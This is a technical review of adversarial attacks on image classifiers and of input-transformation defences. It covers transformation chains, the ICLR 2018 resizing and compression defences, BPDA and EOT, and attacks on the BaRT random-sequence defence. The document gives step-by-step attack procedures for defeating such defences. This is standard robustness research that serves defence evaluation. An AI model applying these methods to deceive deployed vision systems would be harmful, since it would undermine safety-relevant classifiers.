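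The order of the transformations affects how often the attack succeeds. Against an ImageNet network trained on pixel perturbations, changing the contrast and then adding the pixel perturbation succeeded on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. With rotation in place of the contrast change, the rates were 60.6% when the perturbation was added last and 52.5% when it was added first. This is probably because a perturbation added last fits the image the network receives, while one added earlier has to work after an operation it wasn't designed for. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same weakness in printed photographs.

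### Training against pixel changes doesn't protect against the chain

The next table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Hsiung and colleagues trained the last one on the six-operation chain, starting from a network that already resisted pixel perturbations.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on pixel perturbations | Trained on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
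| None | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| Hue | 81.8% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Saturation | 94.0% | 84.8% | 80.8% |
| Rotation | 88.1% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| Brightness | 92.1% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Contrast | 93.7% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Pixel perturbation | 0.0% | 53.5% | 46.6% |
| First five, random order | 59.7% | 31.5% | 69.9% |
| First five, optimised order | 44.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |
| All six, random order | 0.0% | 10.8% | 32.3% |
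| All six, optimised order | 0.0% | 3.7% | 21.8% |

The five operations, applied together in the optimised order, lower the ordinary network's accuracy by 51 percentage points, whereas the drops they cause separately add up to only 26. Operations too weak to change the label alone can change it together, as is also true of the transformations that undo an attack.

Training on pixel perturbations helps very little against the full chain and makes the network more vulnerable to the five other operations. Among images the networks originally classified correctly, these five operations fooled the pixel-trained network on 75.5% and the ordinary one on 53.6%, so the pixel-trained network's lower accuracy on clean images doesn't explain its greater vulnerability. The same pattern held on ImageNet, where the pixel-trained network kept 9.0% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%.

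Engstrom and colleagues also found little benefit from pixel training. Their grid search reduced the accuracy of a pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network to 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the pixel-trained network did much worse than the ordinary one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%.

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading pixel-robust models under AutoAttack and under the chain. The AutoAttack ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the chain ranking when the chain's attacks ran in a random order, and 0.38 when the order was optimised. The researchers took this as a sign that pixel tests alone are inadequate. But the correlation between the two chain rankings was even lower, at 0.16, so the ten models may have been too similar for any of these rankings to mean much.

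Training on the chain protects the network much better, but somewhat reduces its clean accuracy and its resistance to pixel perturbations. Hsiung and colleagues tested the network with the same attack they had used in training, so a stronger search could lower the figures.

### How strong the chain is

The chain succeeds partly because the attacker can choose from a wide range of hues. Changing the hue alone reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%, a larger drop than any of the other four colour and rotation changes caused. A large change in hue, such as turning a lemon blue, may sometimes remove information that a person would also use to recognise the object.

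*MultiRobustBench* (2023), by contrast, argues that operations applied equally to a whole image are weaker than attacks that move or recolour pixels individually, so it is unclear how well *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark built on the six-operation chain, measures robustness to several kinds of attack. The results in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) support this for single operations. A pixel-trained model kept only 43.5% accuracy when an attacker could move pixels individually, compared with the 79.5% that Hsiung and colleagues measured for rotation, though the models differ, so the comparison is rough. The first model classified only 13.2% of images correctly under every one of the twelve attacks tested, each applied separately. The six-operation chain reduced a similar network's accuracy to 3.7%, so a sequence of individually weak operations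 can still be a strong attack.

More recent work has extended the idea but has not settled which chain is strongest. *DASH* (2025) describes an attack that learns how to mix several existing attacks at each stage before passing the image to the next. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition models using a two-step chain that changes the style of a face and then adds a pixel perturbation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains models against pixel attacks and 18 other kinds of attack, but leaves combined perturbations to future research.

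Changing a network's design can remove most of its weakness to a single operation. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) let an attacker shift images by any whole number of pixels, up to six in each direction, and pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Two ordinary vision transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy. Versions built to respond consistently to shifts lost 2% or less, even when the attacker could also use half-pixel shifts.

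## The ICLR 2018 defences: random resizing, cropping and compression

If printing or blurring can undo an attack, a defender can transform every image before classifying it. Two of the best-known defences that do this appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One crops, compresses or rebuilds the image, and the other resizes it at random. Both did well in their designers' tests but failed the same year against attackers who took the transformation into account.

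### Cropping, compressing and rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarges each to 224 by 224 and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256.
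- JPEG compression runs at quality 75 out of 100.
- Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixel values at random and builds a smooth image that roughly agrees with the rest.
- Image quilting replaces each 5-by-5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. In some tests it picks at random among the ten most similar.

Total variation minimisation finds the image z that solves

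minimise ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here m is 1 for the values the defence kept and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term keeps z close to the values the defence kept. The second, with λ = 0.03, removes fine detail, which the defenders hoped would include the perturbation.

They used four non-targeted attacks: FGSM, iterative FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps toward the nearest wrong label. They measured each perturbation by its Euclidean length divided by the image's.

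The attacker did not know about the transformation in any of these tests. In the "grey-box" tests, the attacker had only the network's weights. In the "black-box" tests, the attacker designed the attacks against an ordinary network, while the defender used one trained on transformed images. Quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks in the black-box tests, even when the perturbation's L2 norm was nearly 8% of the image's.

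The table shows the harder grey-box case, in which the attacker had the weights of the network trained on transformed images. On average, the perturbation's L2 norm was 6% of the image's.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
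| Carlini and Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

For comparison, an adversarially trained network kept only 5.1% accuracy against the iterative attack and 1.8% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network.

"Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations" attributed the strength of its two best defences, total variation minimisation and quilting, to a lack of usable gradients and to randomness, which it called "particularly crucial". A random transformation forces an attacker to fool the network on a distribution of images instead of one. But the paper left attacks designed to get around the transformations to future work.

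### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at random inside a black frame 331 pixels wide. An image r pixels wide has (332 − r)² possible positions, so the number of patterns is

33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528.

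The defence needs no retraining. The four test networks still correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the images they had originally classified correctly after those images were randomly resized and padded.

Xie and colleagues considered three attackers, all using non-targeted attacks. The first didn't know about the defence, the second planned for one fixed pattern, and the third planned for 21 fixed patterns at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception v3.

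| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

FGSM, the simplest attack, was the most successful in every column. It makes the largest change its perturbation budget allows. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that alters the label, so shifting the image can more easily undo their effect.

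The third attacker overfitted to the patterns it optimized against. Using Carlini and Wagner's attack, it cut accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but only to 62.9% on new ones. Overfitting occurred even with four possible positions. When the attacker optimized against three of them, accuracy was 0.8% on those three and 70.2% on the fourth.

Xie and colleagues concluded that the strongest attack would account for all 12,528 patterns, but that this was "computationally impossible". They combined the defence with an adversarially trained network and came second of 107 teams in a 2017 competition, with a score of 0.924. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773.

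### Three kinds of obscured gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued that defences like these obscure the gradients attackers use to find adversarial images but don't eliminate the images. They described three ways a defence can obscure gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the output of some step changes in jumps. Reducing the bit depth causes jumps because it rounds values, and quilting causes them because it picks whole patches from a database. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient.

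A stochastic gradient changes from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices, so the gradient for one random crop may be a poor guide to the next crop.

An exploding or vanishing gradient comes from a long chain of computations, such as a defence that runs an image through a network repeatedly. Scaling the gradient by 0.9 at each of 100 steps shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 at each step makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

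A defence may be obscuring its gradients if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient steps miss. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the problem is with the attack.

### BPDA: the real step forward, a stand-in backward

For shattered gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write g for the step without a useful gradient and f for the classifier after it. The attacker needs a smooth function h that gives roughly the same output as g. The attack then works as follows:

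1. Run the current image x through the real step to get g(x), and run that through the classifier to get the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Pass this gradient back to x using the slopes of h in place of those of g.
4. Take a PGD step, return to the budget and repeat.

Many defences try to change a clean image as little as possible, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker can then use the identity function, h(x) = x, as the stand-in. Its slope is 1, so the third step passes the gradient back unchanged, and the attacker can run g without knowing how it works.

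In the two-feature model with margin 4x₁ − x₂ and input (1, 1), a defence that rounds both features to whole numbers makes the true gradient zero, so ordinary PGD never moves. BPDA instead uses the slopes 4 and −1 at the rounded point, which give it a useful direction even when the loss doesn't change. With steps of 0.2, it moves to (0.8, 1.2) and then (0.6, 1.4), both of which round back to (1, 1) and leave the margin at 3. The third step reaches (0.4, 1.6), which rounds to (0, 2), and the margin drops to −2.

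The attacker must keep the real transformation in the forward pass and use the stand-in only in the backward pass. Otherwise the attack computes gradients at inputs the classifier never receives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in in both passes made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

BPDA can't always use the identity function to approximate a defence. One ICLR defence, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the output had a different form from the input, the attack needed a smooth approximation of the encoding's jumps. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the network's accuracy was 50% under the defenders' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

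When a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT. At each attack step, the attacker runs the real transformation with several random settings, such as which pixel values to drop, uses BPDA to pass each gradient back through it, and averages the gradients.

For some long chains, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the defence g by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can search over z. BPDA can also avoid differentiating through the chain.

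### No accuracy left

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Guo and colleagues' five defences using EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods for total variation minimisation and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0%, even for the strongest defence, which had kept over 60% in the original tests at the smallest budget. Their attack on Xie and colleagues' defence used EOT alone and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Its budget was 0.031 per pixel, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) that FGSM had needed to reach 32.8%.

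Both attacks targeted random wrong labels on 1,000 ImageNet images and reached them every time, so the non-targeted success rate was also 100%. For random resizing, an attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the network on all ten draws.

The budget against Guo and colleagues' defences is less certain. The paper gives the root-mean-square change per pixel as 0.005 in its summary of results but 0.05 in its text, and gives the relative size of the change as 1% of the image's L2 norm. A typical pixel value is around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so only 0.005 fits the 1%. A change of 0.05 would be about 10%, more than the 6% to 8% at which Guo and colleagues reported their main results.

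Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the two defences as part of a survey of nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven of the nine relied on obscured gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy at different perturbation budgets. The survey is limited to one conference, but it includes every paper there that met the criteria, so the attackers didn't simply pick easy targets.

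The new attack contradicts Guo and colleagues' claim that randomness and missing gradients make the defence hard to get around, but not their test results, which covered only attackers who didn't know about the transformation. After speaking with them, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner added that the defence might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how the quilting worked.

### Whether the attacker needs to average

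EOT did not need to try every pattern to solve the problem that Xie and colleagues had called impossible. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the attacker needed EOT at all. They reran published attacks with one random draw per step, which reduced them to ordinary PGD or a similar iterative search, sometimes with more steps or smaller ones. The table counts gradient computations, which are the number of steps multiplied by the draws per step.

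| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

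Against random resizing, the attack without EOT used at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, under 2% of them, and still succeeded every time. The 21-pattern attack had failed because it used the same 21 patterns at every step. Drawing a new pattern at each step avoids this failure, even when only one is drawn.

Gao and colleagues explain that many small steps already average over the randomness. Suppose raising a certain pixel increases the loss on 60% of draws and lowers it on 40%. Over 100 steps, PGD raises the pixel about 60 times and lowers it about 40 times, so the pixel ends up about 20 steps higher. With large steps, the pixel would swing between the lowest and highest values the attack allows, and its final value would depend mostly on the last few draws. For random cropping, they made the steps a hundred times smaller, which fits this explanation.

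The first four rows don't show that EOT is wasteful, because the attacks that used it may have computed more gradients than they needed. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* has an appendix that compares attacks on the fourth defence with and without EOT by total number of gradients. Accuracy fell almost equally fast under both, as long as the attack without EOT took smaller steps. The test covered only cropping out of Guo and colleagues' five transformations. Gao and colleagues call the repeated attacks non-targeted, but the original attacks on ImageNet were targeted, so it isn't clear which kind of success the first two rows measure.

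They also compared the two at equal numbers of gradients on other defences. Against rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw and 10 steps with five draws both succeeded on 100% of images when non-targeted and 99.0% when targeted. Against a defence that added several types of random noise, 100 gradients were enough for nearly 100% success either way.

EOT did help when the defence added strong Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of half the pixel range. A targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws succeeded on 40.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw. With half as much noise, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps. The low-noise results agree with an earlier paper, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, which reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its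 own randomised classifier.

### Tolerance and protection

A defender can make a transformation more random, but then the network starts to misclassify clean images too. Defenders usually address this by training the network on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network F gives the same label before and after every transformation, so that F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every random draw of t. Then the transformation can't protect the network, because any adversarial image that fools F without the defence also fools it with the defence.

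For partial tolerance, they prove a result about a simple classifier that checks whether a single number is above zero. The number is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the attacker may move it by 1. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Training can only move the classifier's threshold, and the trained classifier may also take a majority vote over many draws of the noise.

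The second column below gives their measure of robustness, the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of these, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, threshold still at 0 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
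| Noise, threshold moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, threshold at 1, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, the classifier agrees more often with the undefended one. Its clean accuracy rises and its robustness, by this measure, falls. A majority vote then cancels the noise completely and returns both figures to their original values.

The last column is stronger evidence than the theorem. Half of all inputs survive the attack in every case, so the defence saved none on balance. It looked more robust only because it misclassified some inputs before the attack, which left fewer correctly classified inputs for the attack to change. The exact equality depends on the attacker's budget being 1. With a budget of 0.5, 69% of inputs survive without noise, but only 64% survive with noise and the threshold at 1.

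Real networks can adapt in more ways than by moving one threshold. Training on transformed images might teach a network better features, or make it tolerate transformations of clean images but not of adversarial ones, and the theorem rules out neither possibility. Gao and colleagues recommend this selective tolerance as a goal for new defences.

They therefore also measured the effect on real networks, using random sequences of up to six transformations on a ten-label subset of ImageNet. Training on these sequences raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the same attack, which had previously succeeded only part of the time, now succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

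The result for Gaussian noise was less clear. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports, in its appendix, a 100-step targeted attack on CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy, before training | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
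| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attack became more successful after training at every noise level, as the argument predicts. But before training, the network barely worked as a classifier. Random guessing among ten labels gives 10% accuracy, and an attack can't change the output of a network that doesn't respond to its input. The trained networks still had some protection. At a noise level of 0.25, the network had 77.9% clean accuracy, and this targeted attack failed about 70% of the time, though a non-targeted attack would probably have done better. The results support a trade-off between tolerance and protection, but they don't show that training always removes all of the protection.

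### What randomness costs the attacker

Randomness can slow attacks that it can't stop, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that this doesn't make a network more robust to white-box attackers, even if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This seems right when the attacker has a copy of the model and can work in private for as long as necessary.

Random resizing also added only modestly to the computation an attack needed. The attack without EOT used 200 gradients, roughly 10 to 30 times the 7 to 20 steps that Mądry and colleagues had used against networks without random transformations, but Gao and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Their comparisons between attacks with equal numbers of gradients show how best to use a fixed number against a random defence. Measuring how much computation randomness adds would require attacking the same network with and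 without it until both attacks reached the same success rate.

More recent defences can take more computation to attack. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a random defence against attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, keeping everything else fixed. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the defence's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.3 points at the largest budget, so more draws might lower it further. However, using 20 draws also took four times as many gradients as using 5, and using the extra gradients for more steps instead might have produced some of the same drop.

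*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives one reason why EOT attacks are slow. It studies defences that add random noise to an image and then remove it in many steps. The EOT gradient had an average correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the noise the defence drew. To a first approximation, a step in the EOT direction would raise the loss on that draw about a sixth as fast as the best step of the same length. The attack would still move in the right direction, but considerably more slowly.

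Defenders also object to how attackers count successes. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a random classifier should be judged by its average prediction over many draws, and that the 10 to 30 draws typical of published attacks may be too few to estimate it. This is a fair point about scoring, and Gao and colleagues addressed it in their main tests by taking a majority vote over 500 predictions. But averaging also makes the final prediction nearly deterministic. This protects the defender from unlucky draws but gives the attacker a fixed target, even if estimating its gradient takes a lot of computation.

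*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. Randomness is easier to justify when the attacker has no copy of the model. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations make it hard for an attacker with few queries to find an image that fools the network consistently. Even then, an attacker who works out which transformations the system uses can average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the transformations.

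## The Barrage of Random Transforms: a random sequence as a defence

By 2018, attackers had broken random resizing, cropping and compression individually. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many such weak defences into one random sequence. Their defence, BaRT, passes each image through up to ten transformations before a network classifies it. The team reported in NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* that they could reliably defeat each transformation on its own, but they hoped that no single perturbation would survive all the possible sequences.

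### How BaRT draws a sequence

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups, which include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains, the choice of transformations, their order and their strengths are all random. For each image, the defence works as follows:

1. Choose k of the ten groups at random, and one transformation from each.
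2. Put the chosen transformations in a random order.
3. Draw a random strength for each one, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95.
4. Apply them one after another and classify the result.

When k is 10, the defence uses every group, in any of 10! (about 3.6 million) orders. Five of the groups offer a choice of transformations, with 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7 options, which makes 672 combinations. That gives about 2.4 billion sequences, without counting the random strengths. By comparison, the random resizing defence of Xie and colleagues had 12,528 patterns.

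BaRT's designers fine-tuned the network on transformed images so that it could still classify images after a random sequence of transformations. BaRT can classify one transformed copy of an image or combine the predictions for several copies. In the designers' tests with five transformations, combining predictions restored accuracy on clean images to that of the undefended network but didn't improve accuracy under attack.

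### The claim of a 24-fold improvement

NVIDIA gives these results on ImageNet, counting only the network's top label.

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, no defence | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

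The claimed 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%, and it is so large mainly because the adversarially trained network did so badly. Its developers had trained it against FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. The gain of 34.5 percentage points is still substantial if the attack was strong enough.

The attack combined PGD with EOT, taking up to 40 draws per step, and used BPDA to get gradients through the transformations. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. The team also argued that BaRT makes attacks require too much computation, since running all of theirs took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX, a server with several graphics processors. But that total covers every experiment, so it doesn't show how long it takes to attack one image.

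The designers had some evidence that the attack failed for a fundamental reason. With five transformations, increasing the number of attack steps from 40 to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. With ten transformations, the gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.016. They concluded that the attack kept changing direction without making progress because no perturbation could work against so many sequences.

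Another explanation is that good perturbations exist but the attacker's gradients are too noisy to find them quickly. Two unrelated directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, so a similarity of 0.016 is small but well above chance. The gradients may still have shared a weak common direction, which an attacker could find by averaging them over many steps.

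### Why trained stand-ins failed in a sequence

Sitawarin and colleagues first tested whether BPDA had given the attacker useful gradients. BaRT's designers helped with the details but couldn't release their code or trained network, so the team rebuilt the defence. Their version applied ten transformations to each image from a set of 26, which left out a few of the originals, including a patented one. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps.

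To attack BaRT with BPDA, its designers trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradients in the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with using the identity function and with using the exact gradient wherever a transformation has one. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Source of the gradients | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
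|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients where available, otherwise trained stand-ins | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Both versions had a clean accuracy of about 88%. Changing only the source of the gradients cut the defence's apparent robustness by half or more. The five transformations without exact gradients added no measurable protection against the best attack.

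Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the trained stand-ins failed, including that they can't move pixels far. Each stand-in has five layers with filters 5 pixels wide and one with filters 3 pixels wide, so an output pixel can depend on input pixels at most 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 places away. If the defence crops 40 pixels from the left edge of a 224-pixel-wide image and enlarges the rest, the new left edge comes from 40 pixels further in. The stand-in can't represent that connection, so it sends the gradient back to the wrong pixels.

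The stand-ins may also have been poor imitations within their reach. The team trained each one until its mean squared error per pixel was below 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget of 0.063. Even an accurate output doesn't guarantee accurate slopes. In a smooth area such as a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so an imitation can copy the wrong neighbour and still have a low error.

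The team trained the stand-ins on ordinary images, but in an attack on a sequence, every stand-in after the first receives images that earlier transformations have already changed. The stand-ins' errors also compound, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of ten stand-ins kept 90% of the useful part of the gradient and the errors were independent, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would remain.

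The experiment doesn't separate these causes. But the identity function, which can't move pixels at all, worked better than the trained approximations, so their limited ability to move pixels can't explain why they did worse. Inaccurate gradients and compounding errors are more likely causes.

### Why random sequences make gradients noisy

Even exact gradients vary with the randomly drawn sequence of transforms. A flip moves a pixel to the other side of the image, a crop may remove it, and solarising, which inverts bright values, can reverse the effect of changing it. A change that raises the loss under one sequence may therefore lower it under another.

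EOT handles this by averaging over several draws, but a few draws may not be enough. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss at an average rate of 1, and this rate varies between draws in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging ten gives it about 74% of the time, and averaging a hundred about 98%.

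Sitawarin and colleagues measured the gradient noise in their own defence, which was built like BaRT but used only differentiable transformations. They calculated the variance across draws of the gradient's sign at each pixel, which is +1 or −1. Under basic EOT, the variance was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 that occurs when the two signs are equally common. The variance equals 1 − m², where m is the average sign, so m is typically about 0.17 in magnitude. This means about 59% of draws give one direction to move a typical pixel, and 41% give the other.

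Optimisation theory gives a rough idea of the cost. For a smooth, convex problem with a suitable step size, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Without noise, halving the error takes twice as many steps. When noise dominates, it takes four times as many. Averaging n draws divides σ by √n, so the second term becomes σ/√(nT), which depends only on the total number of gradients. This fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that many steps with one draw often work as well as fewer steps with several. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide.

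The random order of the transformations adds to the noise in the gradients. Basic EOT draws a new order for every copy of the image. Sitawarin and colleagues instead used the same order for all the copies within a step, changing only the strengths and whether each transformation applied, and drew a new order for the next step. Each gradient is then biased towards one order, but the variance fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94, and robust accuracy fell much further, from 70.79% to 51.44%.

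### A stronger attack

To make sure they were attacking a good defence, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned theirs first. They started with 33 transformations and used Bayesian optimisation to adjust the strength or probability of each one. Their final Imagenette defence draws 14 of 18 transformations for each copy of the image and may skip some of those it draws. It classifies 20 copies and averages the probabilities:

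g(x) = (1/20) Σ softmax(f(t(x; θᵢ))).

Here f gives the network's raw scores and θᵢ stands for the random choices behind copy i. The new attack on this defence takes many steps like this:

1. Draw ten random versions of the sequence, all in the same order.
2. Average the network's raw scores over the ten transformed copies.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin loss on these averages, giving more weight to the network's skip connections.
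4. Take the sign of the gradient and add it to several running totals, each of which forgets old gradients at a different rate.
5. Move the image by the average of the running totals, scaled by the step size, and keep it within the budget.

#### The margin of the average scores

Basic EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each copy and averages the losses, which gives the copies very unequal influence. Suppose there are two labels and three copies have margins of 6, 1 and −3. The cross-entropy gradient weights each copy by one minus the probability of the true label, so the weights are 0.0025, 0.27 and 0.95. The copy that the network already misclassifies gets nearly 400 times the weight of the copy with the largest margin.

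Averaging the scores first gives each copy the same weight. It also pushes all the copies toward the same wrong label, the one with the highest average score, whereas separate losses may push one copy toward "dog" and another toward "teapot". In the team's measurements, gradients varied less with this loss than with basic EOT.

#### More weight on skip connections

The target was a residual network, in which each block adds a correction r(x) to its input x. The gradient passes back through both the correction and the skip connection, which carries x unchanged to the addition. The attack multiplies the part that passes through the correction by 0.5, so a path through three corrections keeps an eighth of its usual weight.

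Attackers had developed this technique to make adversarial images transfer between networks. Sitawarin and colleagues reasoned that a random defence is like an endless collection of networks, one for each random draw. The attacker builds an image on a few of them and needs it to work on the rest. The team also tried three other transfer techniques, but only the one with skip connections consistently helped.

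#### Several kinds of momentum

With momentum, each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of only the latest one. If the total keeps 90% of its value at each step, it reflects roughly the last ten gradients, and at 99% it reflects roughly the last hundred. Keeping more of the total averages out more noise but makes the steps slower to adjust when the best direction changes.

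The team found that the best rate varied with the dataset and the transformations, so they used AggMo, an optimiser that keeps several totals with different rates and averages them. Their attack used six totals, but any number from four upward gave about the same result.

### What each part contributed

The full attack lowered the tuned Imagenette defence's accuracy from 89.04% to 6.34%, while basic EOT lowered it to 70.79%. The next table shows how accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, when the attack used ten draws per step and no momentum.

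| Attack without momentum | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of the average probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Margin of the average scores | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Margin with more weight on skip connections | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

The attacks differed little after 50 steps. Beyond that, basic EOT almost stopped improving, while the others continued to improve. Increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 didn't help basic EOT either, so noise can't have been its only problem. The same increase did help the margin attack with skip connections, lowering accuracy from 66.9% to 59.6%.

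Momentum seems to have mattered most. Accuracy fell to 23% with AggMo but without the new loss, and only to 51% with the new loss and the skip connections but no momentum.

It is harder to tell what the loss and the skip connections contributed, because every attack in the table except basic EOT also used one order of transforms per step. Basic EOT with a fixed order reached 51.44%, almost the same as the attack that also had the new loss and skip connections. The number of steps may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the loss and skip connections were useless, but fixing the order contributed more than the table suggests.

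For most images, the attack found a perturbation within a budget of 16/255 that worked despite the many possible sequences, at least against this version of the defence. It needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, which at ten draws per step is over 10,000 gradients. Gao and colleagues had needed only 200 for random resizing.

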